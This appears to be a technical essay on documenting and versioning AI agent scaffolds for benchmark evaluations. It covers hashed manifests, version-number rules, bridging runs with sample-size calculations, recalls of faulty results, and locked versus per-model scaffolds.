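A placeholder should replace the name of the model under test before hashing. The AgentSPEX sample file, for example, lists GPT-5.4 in its settings, so the same scaffold would otherwise get a different hash for every model tested. If a helper model stays the same for every tested model, the manifest should list it under its own name.

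In symbols, let x_k be the standard form of entry k and let H be the hash function. Then

- the hash of each entry is h_k = H(x_k);
- the hash of the manifest is R = H(name_1, h_1, name_2, h_2, …, name_n, h_n).

If two scaffolds have the same R, all their entries match. If they don't, comparing the lists of h_k shows which entries differ.

Suppose a scaffold has one tool, with the description "Run a shell command." The evaluator adds a second sentence, "Output over 10,000 characters is cut." The table shows the manifest before and after this change, with invented four-character hashes for readability.

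| Entry | Contents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Templates | Task message, error messages, summary request | 04ba | 04ba |
| Tool definitions | Name, description and parameters of the shell tool | e92d | **51f7** |
| Tool code | The program that runs the command | a630 | a630 |
| Loop and context settings | Step limit, retries, history rules | 1d88 | 1d88 |
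| Adapter | Code that connects the scaffold to the benchmark | c5f2 | c5f2 |
| Dependencies | Exact versions of other software | 3b09 | 3b09 |
| Manifest | Hash of the seven entries above | 9ae4 | **60d3** |
| First request | Text as sent, with the date and similar values masked | f217 | **8b5c** |

Three of the nine hashes change. The manifest's hash shows that the two scaffolds differ, and the list shows that the difference is in the tool definitions. A reader has to compare the files to find out what changed. The tool code is the same, so the new sentence in the description misleads the model unless the program was already cutting long output.

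Some scaffolds keep a tool's description in the same source file as its code, so editing the description also changes the hash of the tool code unless the evaluator separates the two. Other scaffolds insert tool descriptions into the system prompt. Editing a description then changes the prompt that the model receives, but not the hash of the system prompt's source.

### The scaffold's place in a results table

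*Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test results, defines an agent as a pair of a model and a scaffold. For the six benchmarks its team ran, it combines five models with one scaffold, OpenHands SDK 1.22.0. A results table could likewise identify the model, the scaffold and the dataset, all equally precisely. For the scaffold, it would give a readable name for discussing results, the release number, and the manifest's hash for checking them.

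*PACE* (2026), which tests a defense for agents that use tools, provides a nearly complete run record. It lists the revisions of the scaffold, adapter, model, benchmark and data, along with a fingerprint of the container. It also includes hashes of the prompts for the attack generator and the judge, but not of the agent's own prompt, so readers have to rely on the scaffold's revision to identify that prompt.

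*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) includes a result in its tables only if the run has a complete manifest, which includes the hash of the prompt template, if there is one, and the version of the code that parses the model's actions. A rule like this is probably more effective than asking evaluators to document their work afterwards, when a product may already have updated itself.

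Two runs with the same manifest can still get different scores, because the model's replies vary. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes a manifest, which lets others audit or repeat a run, from a replay bundle, which lets them reproduce it exactly. *PACE* also replays runs exactly, by reusing the model's stored replies, and counts a run with fresh replies as a separate replication.

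### The Harness Card and Every Eval Ever

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card, which describes the scaffold in seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card includes time limits, the format of error messages, the rules for shortening history, and when a person must approve an action. They call it a checklist for attention and don't want it to constrain how people design scaffolds.

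*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, is a shared file format for all kinds of evaluation results, with a public collection that covers more than 22,000 models. The table compares both with the manifest.

| Manifest entry | Harness Card | *Every Eval Ever*, version 0.2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No field | Optional, as part of the prompt template |
| Templates | Format of error messages | Optional prompt template |
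| Tool definitions | List of tools and style of their definitions | Optional list of available tools |
| Tool code | No field | No field |
| Loop and context settings | Detailed description | Optional plan, limits and retry settings |
| Adapter | Only the evaluation's entry point | No field |
| Dependencies | Runtime environment | Name and version of the evaluation library |

The Harness Card describes scaffolds in words and has no field for a release number or a hash, so two scaffolds with quite different wording could both have "minimal schema" on their cards. Even a long description can omit something important. Zhang and colleagues published a table specifying the three scaffolds in their experiment, which they say lists every mechanism that varied. From the logs, they credit part of the improvement over the minimal scaffold to stricter formatting of the model's actions, but the table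 has no row for the action format. The nearest rows describe the parser and the checks on output. Someone who rebuilt the scaffolds from the table could easily miss this change.

But the card is much easier to understand than a list of hashes. A reader can see at once that one scaffold summarizes old steps and another doesn't, or that only one has internet access. The two records work well together, with the card explaining the scaffold and the manifest identifying it.

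*Every Eval Ever* has no top-level field for the scaffold, and its format doesn't allow contributors to add one. Agent settings go into an optional section. The conversion software fills in much of this section automatically when the source is a log from Inspect AI, a common evaluation runner. The recommended identifier for a run combines the evaluation, the model and the record's creation time. If an evaluator runs the same evaluation on one model in two scaffolds, the identifiers differ only in the time.

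Batzner and colleagues give each run an arbitrary unique identifier instead of a fingerprint calculated from its settings, because they don't want to assume that a fixed set of parameters identifies an evaluation. This is sensible for their collection, which accepts incomplete records. Only 23 percent of records include the temperature, averaged over the collection's 31 source formats. Two records with the same gaps could produce the same fingerprint even though the runs differed.

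Their objection doesn't rule out hashing the scaffold, because that hash has a different purpose. Ten reruns should have ten run identifiers and one scaffold hash. But the objection does suggest that evaluators should mark a missing manifest entry as unknown and never count two unknown entries as a match.

### Products with hidden prompts or code

Evaluators often test products whose source code they can't inspect. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), which asks agents to speed up a language model's responses, used OpenCode 1.14.19, Claude Code 2.1.114 and Codex CLI 0.125.0. The paper ties its results to these versions because the internal prompts, tool policies and retry rules of proprietary scaffolds are undocumented and may change. Its team also released the scripts that started each agent. These scripts are part of the scaffold too, because they add a control loop outside the product. If an agent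 stopped before its two hours were up, the script prompted it to continue.

Claude Code 2.1.114 is older than the release in which Anthropic removed its instruction to write less, so the Claude agents in this benchmark may have worked under that instruction. Without the release number, readers would not know about this possibility, though nobody can say whether the instruction affected the agents' results.

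Evaluators can often record more than this. Codex and OpenCode are open source, so an evaluator can identify the exact code. Claude Code is closed source but runs on the user's computer, and Paixão and colleagues captured the first request from 493 of its 494 releases. Tool definitions made up 77 percent of the latest request and the system prompt 13 percent, so recording the system prompt alone would have missed most of the text. For a closed product like this, a good record would include the release number, a hash of the installed program, the settings, any surrounding scripts and the captured requests. The internal rules for retries and history would still be unknown.

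*AlphaEval* states that the command-line interface makes the behavior of closed products fully recorded and reproducible. Logs of tool calls and outputs record what an agent did, but reproducing it requires the old program and an unchanged service behind it. If the whole agent runs on a company's servers, an evaluator may have only the product's name and the test date, which are not enough to establish that two runs used the same scaffold.

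### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Some agents now edit their own scaffolds. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes experiments in which a model attempts a batch of tasks, reads the complete logs and rewrites the program that runs it. The scaffold consists of the source code and a file of notes for the next round. A new version replaces the old one only if it passes some basic checks, such as completing a trial run with a simulated model. In one series, GPT-5.6 Sol expanded a 49-line program to 430 lines after five rounds and 524 after seven.

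This kind of self-modification is easy to record because the scaffold changes only between batches. Each version can have its own manifest, with an added entry for the notes. Xu also evaluated fixed versions on separate tasks, so each score belongs to one identifiable scaffold.

Knowing how a scaffold was evolved, and from what starting program, isn't enough to identify it. Xu ran the first five rounds three times with the same model, starting program and training tasks. The three final scaffolds averaged 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2 on the test tasks, but similar scores don't mean they are the same program. A label such as "the scaffold evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol" would apply to all three, but Xu specifies that the later experiments used the one from the first run.

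Changes during a test are harder to handle. The agent in *BOXBOX* (2026) edits its own scaffold during long optimization projects. On one project, it added a rule for condensing its history after a certain number of messages. On another, it added an instruction to repeat close measurements in alternating order. Xu also mentions Live-SWE-agent, which starts with only a command line and writes new tools while it solves a task.

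If the evaluator restores the original scaffold before every task, the original manifest is still a good identifier. Any tools the agent writes during a task are then part of its work on that task, like any other file it creates, and belong in the log of the run. The manifest should also list the parts of the scaffold that the agent is allowed to edit.

If the changes carry over, no single scaffold produced the score. Let S₀ be the original scaffold and S_i the version after task i. The expected score for one particular sequence of scaffolds is

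(1/n) × [p_1(M, S₀) + p_2(M, S₁) + … + p_n(M, S_{n−1})].

If an agent edits its own code between tasks, a different task order could lead to different edits and a different score. The record therefore needs to include the original manifest, the task order, and a new manifest hash after each task. The same applies to agents whose memory carries over between tasks, even if their code never changes.

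### Trade secrets and misuse

Companies may not want to publish their scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues note that vendors have strong competitive reasons to differentiate theirs. Publishing a scaffold that makes a model much better at attacking computer systems could also give attackers part of that ability.

Keeping the prompts out of a manifest protects little when the product runs on the user's computer, because anyone can capture the requests. The objection is stronger for scaffolds that run on a company's own servers and for those that evaluators build to test dangerous abilities.

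In these cases, the evaluator can publish the manifest's hash and give the files to an outside assessor under a confidentiality agreement. The assessor recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. If a later report gives the same hash, readers know the scaffold hasn't changed, even though they have never seen it. The company also can't replace the files later without the assessor noticing.

*Pollard* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and replaying agents, publishes hashes of private run records but withholds licensed prompts and the model providers' transcripts. Readers can still check how the reported totals follow from the published summaries.

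A plain hash doesn't always keep a secret. If one entry contains only the maximum number of steps, an outsider can hash every number up to 1,000 and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random string r_k to each entry before hashing it:

h_k = H(r_k, x_k).

The assessor keeps the random strings with the files. The company has to use the same string for the same entry in every report, or an unchanged entry would get a new hash. Publishing only the hash of the whole manifest would reveal even less, but readers could no longer see which part of the scaffold had changed.

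The assessor also needs evidence that the deposited files produced the score. A company could deposit one scaffold and test another, and the hash would still match the deposited files. Captured requests make such a switch harder to hide, because the assessor can check their prompts and tool definitions against the files, though attending the test would be better still.

For outsiders who can't see the prompts, a matching hash shows only that two scaffolds are the same. It doesn't help them work out why a score is high or low, or whether the scaffold was any good. A Harness Card could help with some of this without revealing the prompts, for example by listing the step limit, the kinds of tools and the rules for retries, but outsiders would have to trust the assessor that the description is accurate.

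## What a version number should promise about scores

Two manifests with different hashes describe different scaffolds, but the hashes don't show how much the difference matters. Correcting a typo in a code comment changes the hash, and so does replacing every tool. Readers of a results table need to know whether they can compare scores from the old and new scaffolds. Evaluators can tell them with a version number, as long as the number follows a stated rule.

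Many software developers use semantic versioning, in which a version has three numbers, major.minor.patch, as in 2.1.3. Developers raise the first when a change could break other programs that rely on the software, the second when they add features without breaking anything, and the third when they fix bugs. Someone who relies on 2.1.3 should be able to install 2.2.0 without trouble but has to check before moving to 3.0.0. Versions that start with zero come with no such guarantee, because they mark early work in which anything may change.

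In an evaluation, the thing that must not break is the comparison between old and new scores. The three levels could then mean the following:

- A new major version means that readers should not compare old and new scores.
- A new minor version means that the change could have affected scores, but a test showed that any shift is smaller than a stated margin.
- A new patch version means that the change can't have affected scores, because the model receives the same text, has the same tools and limits, and faces the same grader.

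Evaluators can't rely on the scaffold's own release number to show whether scores are comparable across versions, because developers choose that number with users in mind. Claude Code 2.1.69 was numbered as a patch, but it cut the size of the agent's opening request by about three-quarters. Evaluators need a separate version number that covers everything in the configuration except the model.

### Epoch AI's changelog

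Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* has a good example of such a number. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs this coding test on its own infrastructure. Its 2026 changelog for the test has four entries.

| Version | Date | Change | Stated effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | February 12 | Major upgrade of scaffold, environments and token limits | Improved significantly |
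| 2.0.1 | February 13 | Newer release of Inspect, the evaluation runner | None expected |
| 2.0.2 | February 13 | Claude Code and Codex added as scaffolds; token counting fixed for Google's models; new tools for OpenAI models after GPT-5.1 | None expected on existing scores |
| 2.0.3 | March 6 | Tidier logic for giving those OpenAI models their tools, with safeguards for Codex's own tools | None expected on existing scores |

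Epoch AI treated version 2.0.0 as a break in its results, retesting key models and showing only results from that version onward in its default graph. But the changelog gives no figure for the improvement. Someone with an older score for a model that Epoch AI did not retest can't tell whether the upgrade would have added 2 points or 20. Epoch AI could have published the old and new scores of the retested models side by side without any further runs. Even then, readers couldn't have told how much of the gain came from the scaffold, the environments or the token limits, because all three changed together.

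Snorkel AI (2026) was more specific about a change to its own coding benchmark, in which language models grade part of the work. It replaced a single judge with a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and reported that the panel lowers scores by around 4 percent on average. Measuring this effect is easier for a grader change than for a scaffold change, because the evaluator can regrade stored work without running any agent.

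Sometimes arithmetic can show how much a change could affect scores, without a test. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. If a model solved all the other tasks and none of these, leaving them out would raise its score by 3.2 points, and no model's score can shift by more than that. The likely effect is far smaller. Using another leaderboard's results for GPT-5 Mini, Epoch AI calculated a difference of 0.1 points.

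The phrase "existing scores" in the later entries does not cover comparisons between those scores and new ones. Under version 2.0.2, OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.1 receive different tools from their predecessors. The predecessors' scores stay valid, but a comparison between an old and a new OpenAI model now includes a change of tools. This may be the right choice if the new models work best with the new tools, but readers should know about it, and they would not expect it from a change in the third digit of a version number.

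The token-counting fix also matters because Epoch AI's scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left after every turn. A wrong count therefore changes both the text the model reads and the point at which the run must stop. Epoch AI argues that none of the changes in 2.0.2 applied to models it had already tested, which is a good reason to expect no effect on their scores. The changelog gives no such reason for 2.0.1. Inspect supplies one of the scaffold's editing tools, and a new Inspect release could change that tool or its description. Kapoor and colleagues warn, based on more than 21,000 agent runs, that even minor library updates can subtly change how an agent behaves.

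Scores used to calculate other statistics need to keep their version labels. Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks into an index of model capabilities. The index treats the first and second versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, as separate benchmarks, and counts only the second if a model has taken both. SWE-bench Verified is listed once, without a version, although its scaffold changed enough in February 2026 for Epoch AI to separate the old results from the new in its default graph. Epoch AI plans to link each benchmark run to the exact code that produced it, which would let others check such cases.

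### BC-Bench's eight versions

*BC-Bench* went from version 0.1.0 to 0.4.0 in less than eight weeks. It uses one version number for changes to the tasks, the execution environment and the agents, partly to avoid retesting every model after every small update. In practice, the middle number rose when the team reworded task descriptions or prompts or extended the time limit, and the last number rose for new releases of the agents or of a programming tool. When GitHub Copilot CLI went from release 0.0.411 to 1.0.2, the benchmark went from 0.3.0 to 0.3.1.

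This scheme shows what changed but not whether scores are still comparable. The paper tests differences for statistical significance only between results with the same full version number, and it advises caution in comparing any others. In the bug-fixing category, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 55.8 percent of tasks under version 0.2.1 and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 60.8 percent under 0.2.2. Both ran in GitHub Copilot, whose release number had moved from 0.0.409 to 0.0.411. The newer model scored 5 points lower than its predecessor, but the paper does not test the difference. Running either model again under the other version would have made the comparison possible.

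The team did run one model, Claude Opus 4.5 in GitHub Copilot, under two versions. It solved 58.4 percent of the tasks under version 0.1.0 and 59.8 percent under 0.2.0, averaged over five runs each. For 0.2.0, the team had clarified task descriptions, made the prompt more precise and installed a newer Copilot. Opus 4.6 was tested only under 0.2.0, where it leads Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points. If the team had not rerun Opus 4.5, that lead would have appeared to be 6.7 points.

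Version 0.4.0 probably needed a larger version increment. It doubled the agents' time limit from 30 to 60 minutes and blocked their internet access, which changes what the score measures even if the average barely moves. In the early runs that Liu and Han discarded, attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models passed 96 percent of the time if the agent had fetched the official fix and 71 percent if it had never used the network. Part of this gap may come from differences between the tasks. Also, many of *BC-Bench*'s tasks come from a private repository whose fixes are not online.

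### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR's main measure of a model is its time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is likely to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. In moving from version 1.0 to 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also replaced Vivaria, an evaluation runner it had built, with Inspect.

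METR estimated new time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold's tool calls, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend. METR therefore combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models to calculate the trend since 2019.

METR also tested several models in both runners on the same tasks, so readers can partly separate the two changes. The table gives the estimated time horizons in minutes.

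| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

A new runner may change scores even when the tasks stay the same. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often in Vivaria than in the new runner. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and performed slightly better with Vivaria's. The larger jump in Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was not significant, because a time horizon can depend heavily on a few long tasks.

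METR concludes that the new runner explains a relatively small share of the changes between versions. That is clearly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, the estimate fell from 9.2 to about 5 minutes. The runner accounts for between a quarter and three-quarters of that fall, depending on which change is applied first in the calculation, and the estimates are too imprecise for a firmer answer.

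The shift in GPT-4o's estimate matters because version 1.1 also shows faster progress. The doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days under the old version to 131 days under the new one, partly because the estimates for older models fell. If the new runner generally lowered older models' estimates as much as GPT-4o's, it would explain some of the steeper trend. But a test of a March 2023 version of GPT-4 suggests that the runner is not the main cause. METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria, the old runner, before the model was retired, and its estimate still fell by 35 percent.

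METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and that the measured quantity has therefore changed a little. Under the scheme above, that would call for version 2.0. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, handles the break well by letting readers switch between the two versions. But its update log for March 3, 2026 lists the correction of a statistical mistake that had affected the measurements, and the version stayed at 1.1. An estimate copied in February and labeled "Time Horizon 1.1" may therefore differ from today's estimate under the same label.

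### Testing whether a change matters

"Not expected to affect scores" is a prediction that evaluators can test with a bridging run, which compares an already tested model's results in the old and new scaffolds task by task. METR's runs in two evaluation runners served this purpose, and *BC-Bench*'s second test of Opus 4.5 did so by accident.

The number of tasks it takes to detect a shift follows from the flip rate. For each task, let d be +1 if the model passes only in the new scaffold, −1 if it passes only in the old one, and 0 if the outcome is the same. The average of d over all tasks is the shift in score, δ. The average of d² is the flip rate, f, because d² is 1 for every task that flips and 0 for every other. The variance of d is therefore f − δ², and with n tasks the standard error of the measured shift is

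SE = √((f − δ²) / n).

By the usual convention, a shift counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a real shift to pass this threshold in 80 percent of experiments, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (f − δ²) / δ².

If f is 13 percent, Liu and Han's median for a rerun on hard tasks, and δ is 5 points, the required number of tasks is 7.85 × (0.13 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 400. Because δ is squared in the denominator, detecting a shift one-fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many tasks.

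Liu and Han used an exact test instead of this approximation. They found that, at a flip rate of 14 percent, 447 tasks give an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 5.2 points, whereas the formula gives 4.9 points. They warn that such approximate formulas are too optimistic at every sample size, so a careful evaluator should add about a tenth to the numbers here.

The approximation fails for small benchmarks. If five tasks flip and all five favor the same scaffold, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so a significant result requires at least six flips. On 45 tasks, only about six flip, and Liu and Han calculate that no shift of any size reaches 80 percent power. Anyone who bridges two versions with 45 tasks will usually find "no significant difference" even if the new scaffold is much worse.

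That is also why a patch note should not rest on the absence of a significant difference. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest shift that readers could ignore, then calculates a 90 percent interval for the shift. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides, the two versions pass as equivalent, with at most a 5 percent chance of passing if the true shift is as large as the margin. If the true shift is zero, passing with 80 percent probability takes about

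n = 8.56 × f / margin².

The table gives both sample sizes for a flip rate of 13 percent.

| Shift or margin | Tasks needed to detect the shift | Tasks needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | 450 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 1,240 |
| 2 points | 2,540 | 2,780 |
| 1 point | 10,200 | 11,100 |

Ruling out a larger shift takes more tasks when the true shift is small but not zero than when it is zero. For example, if the true shift is 1 point, ruling out a shift larger than 5 points takes about 500 tasks.

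*BC-Bench*'s two results for Opus 4.5 differ by 1.4 points. Allowing for the small number of runs, the published uncertainties imply a 90 percent interval of about −1 to +4 for the shift, so the two versions pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points but not 3. With Claude Opus 5.5 on Liu and Han's larger task set, the interval for Claude Code's lead over OpenCode ran from 0.2 to 3.5 points. The scaffolds probably differ slightly for this model, but they still pass the test with a 5-point margin.

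Evaluators should publish the equivalence margin before the run. Liu and Han first set theirs at 10 points, then tightened it to 5 after running the larger set. This made their test harder to pass, but an evaluator defending a new release would be tempted to widen the margin instead. The right size depends on how readers use the scores. If the top eight entries on a leaderboard lie within 3 points of one another, a 5-point margin is too wide, because two versions could count as equivalent and still differ by enough to change the ranking.

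Few benchmarks have 1,000 tasks, let alone 10,000, but repeated runs can partly make up for this. If both scaffolds attempt every task r times, the number of tasks needed falls from n to about n / r. Detecting a 1-point shift on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would then take about 20 runs per scaffold. The power analysis that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite gives 36. Noisier agents would explain the difference if their scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, rather than the 1.1 points implied by a flip rate of 13 percent.

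A bridge needs fewer tasks to detect a given shift when the model is consistent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash flipped only 6 to 8 percent of tasks on Liu and Han's larger set, so the same 445 tasks could reveal a shift as small as 3.7 points. But a model that solves nearly every task is a poor choice even if it never flips, because a better scaffold can barely raise its score.

Testing on one model is not enough either. METR's new runner affected GPT-4o and o3 but had no detectable effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so an evaluator who tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have concluded that the switch was harmless. A sensible set would include models of different strengths from several developers. Evaluators also have to run the tests while the old models are available, as METR did with the retiring GPT-4.

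### The cost of bridging frequent releases

An attempt at one of Liu and Han's hard tasks cost about $0.40 with Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, 400 attempts in a new scaffold cost $160, if the evaluator has kept the task-by-task results from the old one. Twenty runs of 500 tasks would cost $4,000, and the old scaffold would also need twenty runs. Other benchmarks are more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each, and estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, would cost about $20,000. METR runs each task six times and typically needs at least one or two weeks for each new model.

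Testing OpenCode's 18 releases a week with a single model would therefore cost almost $2,900 a week, and the tests would reliably detect only shifts of 5 points or more. At the usual significance level, one in 20 harmless releases would also fail by chance, which is about one false alarm a week. If ten releases in a row each lowered the score by 1 point, most would still pass a comparison with the previous release, even though the score would fall by 10 points in total.

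Evaluators can avoid most of this expense by not adopting every release. *BC-Bench* kept Claude Code at 2.1.47 from its own version 0.2.2 to 0.4.0, a month in which Anthropic published many newer releases. An evaluator who upgrades once a quarter needs four bridging runs per model a year. Each should compare the new scaffold with a fixed reference version, so that the cumulative effect of small losses is visible. However, a frozen scaffold may fall behind what users have. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) shows one way to check. Earlier tests had suggested that the two products were probably no better than METR's own scaffolds. METR repeated the comparison with newer releases and two models and got the same result.

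An evaluator who has stored complete logs can also avoid a bridging run for many changes. The evaluator feeds the recorded model replies and tool outputs to the new scaffold and compares the requests it would send with those in the log. If every request matches to the end of the run, the change made no difference in that run. This replay requires no calls to the model and, unlike a comparison of first requests, covers the later steps. It can miss code that the stored runs never reached, such as the handling of a rare error. Because the tool outputs are recorded, the evaluator also has to test changes to the tools' own code separately.

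The following rules would limit bridging runs to the changes that need them.

| Change | Version number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, token or time budgets, or internet access; work moved from the model to the software | Major | Old and new scores for key models, published together |
| New grading rule | Major, unless the shift is within the margin | Stored work graded again under the new rule |
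| New wording in the system prompt or tool definitions; different history rules, retries or sampling defaults | Minor, if equivalent within the margin; otherwise major | Bridging run with several models |
| Dependency upgrade or reorganized code | Patch, if the replay matches; otherwise as above | Replay of stored runs, plus tests of any changed tool code |
| Support for a new model | Patch, if nothing changes for existing models | Replay for existing models, and a note of what differs for the new one |
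| Comments or documentation that the model never sees | Patch | Comparison of the files |

Under these rules, Epoch AI's versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3 could all have remained patches, but each would have needed a replay rather than just an expectation about its effect on scores. The third row is the most demanding, since rewording a single sentence requires a bridging run. Evaluators can reduce the number of runs by collecting several edits into one minor version and testing them together. If the combined version fails, they will have to find which edit caused the failure, but most combinations should pass.

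An evaluator who lacks the resources for even this could test a random sample of the untested changes. The results would give a rough idea of how far to trust the phrase "not expected". If ten sampled changes all proved harmless, the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as 26 percent.

### Recalling results from a faulty scaffold

Version numbers also help when a scaffold turns out to be defective, because an evaluator who recorded the version used for each score can look up which scores came from the defective one.

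Kapoor and colleagues needed such a recall for τ-bench's airline tasks. They had spent about $1,000 running the few-shot agent from the benchmark's official repository. They then used a language model to search the agents' logs and found that the file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The scores alone would not have revealed the problem. The team excluded every result from this scaffold and dropped the benchmark from its analysis of agent logs, which removed 12 model-scaffold pairings and 550 transcripts.

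The public leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, followed with a notice on December 8, 2025. The notice names the scaffold, explains the fault, and refers readers to the paper for details. Every leaderboard entry names its scaffold, so the affected results were easy to find.

The name alone would not have identified the affected results outside that leaderboard. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* also includes results from τ-bench's few-shot option, but on retail tasks, and these may be sound because the faulty file belongs to the airline tasks. Recalling every result labeled "few-shot" could discard good ones, and recalling only the leaderboard's results would miss any other team that had used the airline file. A manifest with a separate hash for the example file would prevent both errors, because anyone could search published records for the faulty file's hash, and a corrected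 copy would have a different one.

Release numbers are enough to identify affected results when a fault was present only in particular releases. For example, some Claude Code releases included an instruction to write less, and readers can flag results from those releases by their numbers. They can't do this for a paper that gives only a range of versions across that period.

What to do with recalled results depends on the fault. A statistical mistake like the one METR corrected in March 2026 only requires recalculating from stored data, and scores from a faulty grader can be fixed by grading the stored work again. If answers leaked, the runs have to be repeated or withdrawn, because nobody can tell what the model would have done without the leak. In every case, the old entry should stay visible with a note giving the reason and the version that replaced it, since other papers, averages and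 rankings may already have used the number.

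## One scaffold for all models, or the best one for each

Version numbers and bridging runs keep scores comparable when a scaffold changes, but evaluators also have to decide which scaffold each model runs in. They can choose from four main policies.

| Policy | Question it answers | What it hides | What needs a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One locked scaffold for every model | Which model scores higher in this scaffold? | How well the scaffold suits each model | One manifest, with any exceptions for particular models |
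| Each developer's own scaffold | Which complete product scores higher? | How much of the gap comes from the model | Every product's release and settings, with the test date |
| A grid of several scaffolds by several models | Does the ranking hold in other scaffolds? | How models would do in scaffolds outside the grid | A manifest for each scaffold, and a list of untested pairs |
| The best score over a search | How high a score has anyone reached with this model? | How hard the evaluator searched, and how lucky the winner was | Every scaffold tried, the search budget and the selection rule |

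If each model runs in its own scaffold, an evaluation compares only complete agents, so comparing the models themselves requires a shared scaffold. Zhu and colleagues recommend ranking models and agents separately, because one model may lead in a shared scaffold while the strongest product uses another.

Using one scaffold for all models instead of the best one for each can change which model scores higher. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, uses one fixed scaffold for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives results on 731 coding tasks in Terminus-2, which offers the model only a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5. In the developers' published figures, GPT-5.4 leads by 57.7 percent to 53.4. The scaffold explains only part of this reversal, because GPT-5.4 scored 54.7 percent when CAIS ran it in Codex, 3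 points below OpenAI's figure. CAIS had also hidden the repositories' history and blocked GitHub so that agents couldn't look up the fixes, and the developers may have used different settings.

Running each model with each scaffold can show whether a weakness comes from the model or the scaffold. Vats and Golev found that each of three scaffolds had the same typical failures with both models they tested. Goose agents mostly made reasoning errors, OpenHands agents had trouble verifying their work or ran out of turns, and OpenCode agents idled until their time was up. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds could have attributed that scaffold's typical failures to the model.

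### The best of several scores

When an evaluator tries several scaffolds and reports the highest score, that score partly reflects luck. Suppose an evaluator runs ten equally good scaffolds once each on 500 tasks, and 13 percent of tasks switch between pass and fail from one run to the next. Each score then has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.8 points too high. With 100 tasks, the excess is about 4 points. The evaluator can avoid this by rerunning the top scaffold and reporting only the new score.

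Picking the best scaffold separately for each task inflates the score further. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Across all scaffolds combined, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task, which the paper takes as a sign that the scaffolds complement one another. But running a single scaffold twice can also increase the number of tasks solved. If each run solved 90 percent of tasks and the failures were independent, the two runs would together solve 99 percent. The agents' logs are better evidence that the scaffold matters. Opus 4.5's rate of using vision to read material was 3 percent in Claude Code and 62 percent in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold.

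When a developer publishes all its results, readers can see how much a headline score depends on the scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the model's scores in eight scaffold configurations. On DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark, they range from 65.5 percent in OpenCode to 74.2 in mini-SWE-agent. The headline comparison uses the 74.2, just above Opus 5 (74.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0). The scores in the other seven configurations are all below both of those models' scores. DeepSeek says it used mini-SWE-agent to match the benchmark's official setup, so it did not choose the scaffold for its score.

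Reasoning effort can also change which scaffold is best. On the same benchmark, the minimal mode of DeepSeek's own scaffold beat Claude Code by 2.8 points at maximum effort but scored below it at the lowest effort tested. A grid run at a single effort level would not show this.

### The case for locking, premise by premise

Ye and colleagues run every model in *Claw-Eval* in a scaffold they wrote themselves, and they explain why they avoided products such as Claude Code. Spelled out, the argument for locking has four premises:

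1. The score should measure the model.
2. Products differ in their tools and retry rules, so a score obtained in one also reflects its developer's engineering.
3. Products change between releases, so nobody can reproduce the score after an update.
4. A scaffold with no special rules for particular models gives every model an equal chance.

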